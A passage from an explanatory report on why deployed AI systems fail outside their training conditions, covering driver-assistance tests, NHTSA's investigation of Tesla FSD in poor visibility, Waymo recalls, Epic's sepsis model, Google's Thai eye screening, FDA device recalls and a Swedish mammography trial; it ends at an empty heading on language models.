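How the system combines its sensors therefore matters. SMIRK's radar would still detect an object in fog, but SMIRK brakes only if its camera network classifies the object as a pedestrian. *SAMFusion* (2025) presents a method that adjusts how it combines sensors to suit the conditions, and that was trained on 10,046 samples from northern Europe. In the paper's example scenes, all the combined-sensor methods did well by day, and SAMFusion did best in darkness and bad weather. The comparison includes only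 methods that combine sensors, so it doesn't show how much radar or lidar adds to a camera.

### Emergency braking on test tracks

*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA, begins by noting that most public tests of driver assistance take place in ideal conditions. AAA drove four popular crossovers towards a stopped vehicle in simulated moderate to heavy rain. At 25 mph (40 km/h), 17% of runs ended in a collision, according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021). At 35 mph, 33% did, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Keeping Assistance Performance Impeded* (2021).

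The water never reached the road or the tyres, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, so a slippery surface can't explain the collisions. Real rain would also make the road slippery. Dirtying the windscreens with insects and mud had no overall effect. Newer cars did better in AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), where 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%, but this compared model years rather than weather conditions.

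The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested pedestrian braking at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes repeated runs at 25 mph with three 2023 models and an adult dummy crossing the road. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it once. These rates depend on the mix of clothing and lighting that IIHS chose, so they aren't the odds of a collision on a real street. The average reduction in speed, with low beams, is more informative:

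| Dummy's clothing | Honda: no road lighting / 10 lux / 20 lux | Mazda: no road lighting / 10 lux / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The strips resemble those on road workers' outfits and help human drivers recognise a moving person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them.

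The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-best rating, in IIHS's earlier night test, in which the dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyses 5,894 IIHS trials of 212 vehicles, which allow a detailed comparison of day and night but not of pedestrians' clothing. Honda told Streetsblog USA that it would analyse the results of the later "non-standard" testing to improve future models (*Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People*, 2025).

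Low light alone doesn't explain the results. The Honda braked harder for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, and the Forester stopped for nearly everything on the same track. There was evidently enough light for at least one production system, but the Forester has different sensors, so the other two cars may not have captured the same information.

IIHS doesn't know why the two cars failed, and several causes would produce the same test result. One possible cause is a training-data failure, in which the makers trained on too few examples of people in reflective clothing at night. The other possible causes aren't training-data failures. Bright strips may saturate the camera, or lead it to shorten its exposure until the rest of the body goes dark. Engineers may also have programmed the software to ignore bright reflections so that the car doesn't brake for road signs.

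Distinguishing the camera's limits from gaps in the training data would require the camera's recordings and a retrained system. Outsiders can't do this because makers don't publish their training data. The same problem affects the American investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

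## Driving systems that failed on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the company now calls FSD (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. It relies on cameras to detect the road and everything on it. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which those cameras had a poor view. The agency publishes its letters and summaries, but Tesla has kept at least some of its answers confidential.

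### The Tesla investigation

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD driving system after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of them, a Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. This is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and investigators are looking at six more recent incidents (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

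In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as FSD failing to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, it had revised that description to say that FSD's "degradation detection system" failed to detect when the cameras had a poor view and to warn the driver in time. Tesla developed this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

A shortage of training data could therefore affect both the driving network, which has to find cars and people in poor images, and the degradation detector, which has to recognise that the images are poor. NHTSA's closing document for the first phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's replies. In these crashes, the detector did not recognise the problem or did not warn the driver early enough, and FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead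 or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA does not explain what the update changed. The three crashes were training-data failures if Tesla retrained the detector on more examples and this would have prevented them. If Tesla only changed a threshold, its analysis is not evidence about the data.

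The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. These labels are presumably the ones on Tesla's crash records, not those on its training examples.

### What Request 15 could reveal

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Request 15 concerns the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", apparently two versions of the degradation detector. NHTSA wants the same information about each:

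| What NHTSA asked for | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the training, validation and test sets | Whether the test set is large enough to measure rare errors | What the examples show |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in each set | Whether a condition is scarce, and whether the test set shares the shortage | Whether the examples are varied or come from a few drives |
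| Dates when the datasets grew or changed | Whether Tesla added data after a particular crash | Whether the additions were relevant |
| Counts of correct and incorrect detections | The miss rate and the false-alarm rate | The miss rate in each condition |
| The detection threshold, with dates and reasons for any change | Whether Tesla accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms | How the detector would perform at other thresholds |
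| Ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe | Obvious labelling errors and a lack of variety | Poor views that labellers marked as clear |

The counts could hide a serious gap. Suppose a test set has 100,000 video clips, of which 1,000 show a poor view: 900 with glare, 80 with fog and 20 with dust. (All these figures are invented.) The detector catches 855 of the glare clips, 72 of the fog clips and 5 of the dust clips. It also raises a false alarm on 990 of the 99,000 clear clips. Tesla would report 932 true positives, 68 false negatives, 990 false positives and 98,010 true negatives, which give:

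miss rate = 68 / (932 + 68) = 6.8%

false-alarm rate = 990 / (990 + 98,010) = 1%

Neither figure shows that the detector misses 75% of the dust clips. NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break these counts down by condition. But the number of dust examples would alert the agency to the problem, since 20 clips are too few to measure a miss rate reliably.

To judge whether the data represent driving on public roads, the agency would also need to know how often FSD is used in each condition. It asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

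The dates when Tesla added clips to its training data would be useful alongside the crash reports. If Tesla added many dust clips in the summer of 2024, its engineers may have thought the earlier dataset had too few, though the addition might also have been routine. Comparing detectors retrained with and without those clips would provide stronger evidence.

Ten random examples are enough to detect a high rate of labelling errors. If 30% of the labels for a condition were wrong, ten examples would include at least one error 97% of the time. If 5% were wrong, the chance would be 40%. However, NHTSA asked for examples only of conditions that trigger the failsafe. A dusty scene that labellers had marked as clear would not be in the sample, but such mistakes would train the detector to give no warning in dust.

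Request 15 also leaves out the driving network. Complete answers would not show how many examples of vehicles in fog that network was trained on, or why it lost track of the vehicles ahead. Request 8 partly fills this gap by asking how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, but it does not ask about training.

### Where the case stands

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September. The extension did not cover Request 15, so Tesla's answers about training data were still due in August. The memo appears to be the latest public document in the file. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a public reply to the letter, a recall or a decision to close the case.

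Tesla may have answered in private. In August 2025, NHTSA received a reply that has no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025)). Four months later, Tesla asked the agency to keep its data on 22 reported incidents confidential, arguing that publication would help competitors by revealing details of its software and how it investigates incidents (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025)). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers eight more incidents.

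NHTSA has not named training data as the cause of any of the crashes. Request 15 shows that the agency's investigators think the data is worth examining, but they are also pursuing at least three other explanations.

### Radar, thresholds and driver alerts

The removal of radar could explain why FSD lost track of vehicles ahead, since radar still works in fog and glare. In the earlier phase of NHTSA's investigation, Tesla gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for everything related to it. Electrek expects it to show that Tesla knew radar caught situations that cameras missed, but the outlet hasn't seen the document, and its title alone is weak evidence.

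Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar. He said ordinary radar made the system less safe by adding noise. Electrek replies that high-resolution radars are now common. Tests would be better evidence than either argument, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for any it ran in poor visibility before or after the change.

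The lack of radar is a weaker explanation for the missing warnings. Glare can hide the car ahead from a camera, but it also leaves the image visibly washed out. A degradation detector only has to recognise the washed-out image, which is easier than finding the car, and cameras alone should often be enough for this. Thin fog or a distant dust cloud is harder to detect, because most of the image can still look normal.

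**Thresholds set to avoid false alarms.** Tesla had good reason to worry about false alarms, because from late 2021 owners complained that their cars slowed suddenly on fast roads with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 vehicles with such reports and no collisions. Some of the behaviour was consistent with Tesla's move to using cameras alone. Tesla released two updates in early 2022 to address the braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action.

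In the invented test set, 990 of the 1,922 alarms are false, even though the detector raises a false alarm on only 1% of clear clips. Engineers seeing those figures would be tempted to raise the threshold and accept more misses. Request 16 covers changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. For each change, Tesla has to state whether it tuned a threshold, expanded a dataset or improved labels, and whether missed detections increased. These answers, which were due in September, could distinguish a threshold problem from a data problem better than the answers to Request 15.

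The detector's scores on the crash footage would also help. If they were just below the threshold, a lower threshold would have produced a warning. If they were near zero, the detector had not recognised the condition, which would make a gap in the training data more likely. NHTSA requested the available data on each crash but did not specifically ask for these scores in Request 15.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers could more easily overlook the new version, but the change can't explain the fatal crash in 2023. The alert's design also matters only if the system detects poor visibility in time to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

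The agency has asked how long before each crash the last visibility alert appeared. At 60 mph (97 km/h), a car covers about 54 metres in two seconds and typically needs about 70 metres to stop, so even an attentive driver could not brake in time to avoid a stationary vehicle after a two-second warning. If Tesla's records show that the detector picked up the visibility problem much earlier, the alert design was at fault, but if the detector never picked it up, the fault was in the detector or the images it received.

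Several of these causes may have contributed to the same crash. The public documents support the radar explanation mainly for the vehicles that FSD failed to track. They don't show whether the missing warnings came from poor data, a high threshold or something else.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's main defence is that FSD is a driver-assistance system. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, Tesla writes that the driver remains fully responsible for supervising the road and must intervene when necessary. The company also objects to judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres, because driver monitoring, warnings and education are part of its safety design. The degradation detector is therefore especially important, since a driver who doesn't know that FSD has lost track of the car ahead has less reason to intervene.

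Tesla has made broader claims elsewhere. NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If these statements describe the operational design domain, Tesla can hardly argue that the crashes happened outside it.

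In another statement, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". A fleet that large records many rare scenes, but they improve the system only if Tesla finds them, labels them correctly and trains on them, and the company had trouble identifying even the crashes in its own records.

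Tesla has continued to change the system:

- Release notes from December 2024 mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked cameras.
- In January 2025 Tesla updated a separate parking feature so that it would miss fewer cameras blocked by snow or condensation, according to Electrek.
- In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. This could help where ordinary image processing discards detail, but not where the sensor recorded none.

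NHTSA has asked whether the photon-counting work led Tesla to adjust the failsafes' thresholds. If the update changes how the camera images look, a threshold chosen for the old images may not suit the new ones.

### Tesla's evidence for European approval

European rules on driver assistance do not allow some of what FSD does. Tesla therefore sought approval under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which lets a national authority provisionally approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules.

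Tesla compares Full Self-Driving (FSD) with people driving Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In North America in 2025, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, and 48% to 59% fewer minor ones. The comparison covers nearly 2 billion miles of FSD driving and separates motorways from smaller roads, which matters because drivers use FSD more on motorways.

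The company acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for four other things:

- traffic density
- weather and road surface
- time of day and lighting
- how complex the driving situation is

Tesla says it can't currently sort its fleet data by all of these factors, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in different conditions than when they drive themselves. It describes the results as associations, not proof that FSD caused the difference.

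An invented example shows how much this could matter for fog:

| | Collisions per million miles in clear air | Collisions per million miles in fog | Share of miles in fog | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3% | 1.06 |
| FSD | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.5% | 0.64 |

FSD's overall crash rate is 39% lower than the manual rate, although in fog it is three times as dangerous as manual driving. Part of the difference comes from drivers switching FSD off when the weather turns bad. If 3% of FSD's miles were in fog, as with manual driving, its rate would be 0.85, still 20% lower than the manual rate. The overall comparison could therefore be correct without showing how FSD performs in fog. Because Tesla's data don't include how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility, the nine crashes can't be converted into a crash rate for those conditions.

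The collision figures measure FSD and its driver together. If a driver avoids a collision by braking for a car that FSD missed in fog, the figures don't record the miss. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence about the supervised system but weak evidence about what the network can detect. They also cover only cars with Hardware 4, the version that Tesla wants to sell in Europe, whereas NHTSA's investigation includes cars from as far back as the 2016 model year.

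Tesla's engineers have driven 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to FSD. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about twice that distance to show a crash rate no higher than human drivers'. Tesla's engineers could also intervene to prevent collisions.

A separate study used fixed routes in six European cities and comprised more than 230,000 tests, each an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or crossing. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. These results are more useful here because Tesla separated them by weather and time of day, including rain, night and twilight. But repeated passes through the same junctions are not independent tests, and cars on city routes are unlikely to meet blowing dust at motorway speed. Tesla also published videos of FSD driving in low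 visibility without intervention, which show that it can sometimes cope but not how often.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which granted the original approval, stresses in its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. Regulators should therefore be cautious about applying the American collision rates, which make up most of Tesla's fleet evidence, to European cars. NHTSA's findings may also not apply fully to the European version.

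Other EU countries can accept the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD without repeating the tests. Six countries, including the Netherlands, had cleared it by September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. A vote on EU-wide approval was then expected on 6 October. If the original assessment included too few tests in fog, every country that accepted the approval would be relying on the same incomplete testing.

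### Waymo's two recalls

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, so the system can't fall back on warning a driver. The company recalled its driving system twice in mid-2026 for failures on public roads.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Because the car detected the water, more labelled pictures of floods might not have changed what it did. The system may have misjudged the depth, or its rules for deciding when to stop may have been wrong. If it learned when to stop from examples, the training data could still be responsible, because it may have lacked examples of cars stopping at floods.

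The other recall involved failures more like the pedestrian detector's in fog. On 11 and 19 April, in six events, Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles.

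A car may fail in a construction zone because it doesn't recognise the zone, or because it does but gives priority to another hazard. The first problem may come from too few training examples, as Koopman's team suspected of its early perception system. Waymo's software update addressed both problems by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight and making cars slow down when they might be in one. The report does not show whether better recognition came from new training data, new code or a changed threshold, and the field for the cause is blank in both published recall reports.

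Each time, Waymo first narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. On the day of the flood incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. After the May construction events, it restricted motorway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning cars to motorways on 25 June.

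Such restrictions can take effect before anyone knows the cause, and they work whether the fault lies in the data, the sensors or the code, but the company has to know where the dangerous conditions are. Waymo owns all the affected cars and can change where they drive within hours, while Tesla's customers choose when and where to use FSD. Tesla could block FSD in areas with forecast fog, but forecasts won't include a sudden dust cloud or a low sun at the end of a particular street. To switch FSD off in those conditions, the car has to detect them, which is what the degradation detector that NHTSA is investigating is meant to do.

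## Medical systems that performed worse in new hospitals

Hospitals, unlike Tesla's customers, can measure how often an AI product is right, because their records show what it predicted for each patient and what happened afterwards. Doctors who had no part in developing the product can do this without the maker's training data. Medicine therefore offers the clearest evidence of how AI systems perform outside the places that supplied their training data.

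A poor result at a new hospital is hard to explain. The hospital may have different patients or equipment, or its staff may work differently. The labels may also be the cause, especially if they reflect treatment that doctors had already begun.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released a model that regularly gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it using data from three health-care organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

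In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied any of Epic's data, published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

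Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but disagreed with its definition of sepsis. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis and when they will do so. Michigan's test used criteria closer to those of American public-health authorities.

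### Predictions that came after treatment

The Epic model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its late predictions:

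| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered fluids, antibiotics or tests for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed such orders before the patient met the formal criteria. American quality rules encourage early treatment, so a model that relies on these orders looks better than it is.

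Every row covers the same hospital and the same patients, so different patients can't explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.47. Epic's own figures lie within that range. The choice of label and cut-off could therefore explain the whole gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder because the records contain less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but ignored clinicians' orders. When they discarded predictions made after treatment began, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Very roughly, more than half of the Epic model's loss may come from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' orders. Ignoring the orders was not enough to produce a useful early warning, since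 the comparison model's AUC was only 0.51.

### Different patients and a second version

Differences between patients mattered too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the sepsis model from nine hospitals in one American study, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUC was lowest in the two hospitals where sepsis occurred in about 12% of stays, and highest in the two where it occurred in 4% to 5%. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A plausible reason is that such patients often have abnormal readings even without sepsis.

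The mix of patients can also change within a single hospital. In April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Yet Kamran and colleagues cite research that found the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Patients were probably sicker on average, so more of them crossed a fixed alert threshold. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC could have missed the problem.

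Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. For predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Epic changed several things at once, and all four systems had tuned the model locally, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better data.

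The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts. Even with a threshold chosen for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

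The test labels also have a weakness. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard definition that depends partly on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. The model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders, making its predictions look more accurate, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals introduced the model. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, so a model that predicts this label accurately can still warn clinicians too late.

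By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of Epic's other tools:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
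| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Differences in patients probably explain much of the end-of-life tool's drop in performance. Two of the three outside studies included only people with cancer and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered adults aged 65 or older and found an AUC of 0.82. The deterioration tool did about as well in outside hospitals as in Epic's own tests, so a large drop is not inevitable.

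### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a neural network that examines photographs of the eye for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. In Thailand, the network's problems came more from the photographs than from the patients. An early test on Thai patients used 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade, so the test couldn't show how the network would perform on unclear ones.

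For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. Nurses had typically waited one to two weeks for an eye specialist to assess photographs that looked normal, and the network could give a result at once. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The network had learned from high-quality scans, while the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease.

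The developers designed the system to reject poor images because its results on them might be wrong. This protected its accuracy but burdened patients and nurses. Training it on dim photographs labelled by specialists might have let it accept more of them. But if a photograph is too dark to show the retina, only better lighting or another attempt will help. Slow internet connections at some clinics also delayed results, a problem unrelated to the data.

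The network's diagnoses remained accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it. These figures don't measure how often images were rejected. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts that rate at 8% to 39% in the Thai screening.

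In a study of American clinics reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary-care clinics were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. A dataset collected in specialty clinics would therefore misrepresent the photographs that a primary-care product receives, even within one country.

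Google went on to screen more than 200,000 patients worldwide with its eye tool. In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the company writes that it learned that data quality matters more than volume, and that training data should reflect the variety of real patients and images.

### Recalls of cleared devices

The sepsis and eye-screening studies each examine one product closely. Recall records cover far more products but contain less detail about the cause of each failure. The usual 510(k) clearance doesn't require makers to test a device prospectively on patients.

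In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

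In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, but a weaker link after adjustment. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Product type could explain part of this difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

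Ren and colleagues estimated that one typical combined device with no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. These data can't show that a missing study caused a recall, though clinical studies plausibly catch some faults before release.

The recalls also do not show how many devices had faulty training data. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of Lee and colleagues' 182 events, but an ordinary programming mistake can also produce a wrong measurement. Among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the most common reported problem concerned how people used the device. Such problems can arise when a clinic uses a device in a setting its makers did not test, but poor instructions can also cause them.

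Many failures probably go unreported. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health identified 244 stand-alone AI products, including cancer detectors, in categories with no American adverse-event reports or recalls. At least one of them has probably missed a disease. Reporting a mistake takes time, and a radiologist who notices one can overrule the software instead.

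### What makers disclose about their data

A hospital could anticipate some problems if it knew whose records had trained a product, but it can rarely learn this from public documents. Ren and colleagues found a development study (research from the design and training phase) for only 91 of the 903 devices (10%). Even a published development study may not describe the ages and illnesses of the patients in the training data, or the scanners used.

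Makers disclose more about testing, but still not much. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that public documents described a clinical performance study for 505 of the devices. Of those studies, 145 gave information on subgroups by sex and 117 by age. A hospital with unusually old patients could find relevant test information for only 13% of all the devices. For the rest, it would have to ask the maker or test the product on its own records.

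*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices had been tested to see whether patients fared better.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial shows that AI can work well in routine care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared breast screening with and without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women to one of the two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer.

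| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Their rate was 12% lower with AI-supported screening. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

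The share of cancers found at screening is the number found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the improvement in this share therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm.

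A stored collection of mammograms could not have answered the same question, because it can show whether the software marks a known cancer but not whether a radiologist will act on the mark. Its labels also depend partly on earlier human decisions. If the original radiologists saw nothing suspicious, the woman had no biopsy, and the collection may list her as healthy. If the software then correctly marks her cancer, the mark is counted as a false alarm. In the trial, a suspicious finding led to further tests, and the researchers followed the women to count cancers that screening had missed.

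Randomisation also isolates the effect of the software. Both groups came from the same population and attended screening in the same period, so the differences in patients, equipment or clinical practice that complicate the sepsis results are unlikely to explain this result.

Those conditions may differ in another country. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so AI would replace a different procedure. Other countries may also use different mammography machines, and their radiologists may be more or less inclined to follow the software's advice.

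The result applies to one product and version, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The higher detection rate was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to epocrates, but an average over 53,000 women could still hide poor results on a rarely used type of scanner. Another country could check for this by running the software on stored images from its own scanners, but it would have to try the software in its clinics to learn how its radiologists respond to it.

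## Language models whose training data caused faults that release tests missed

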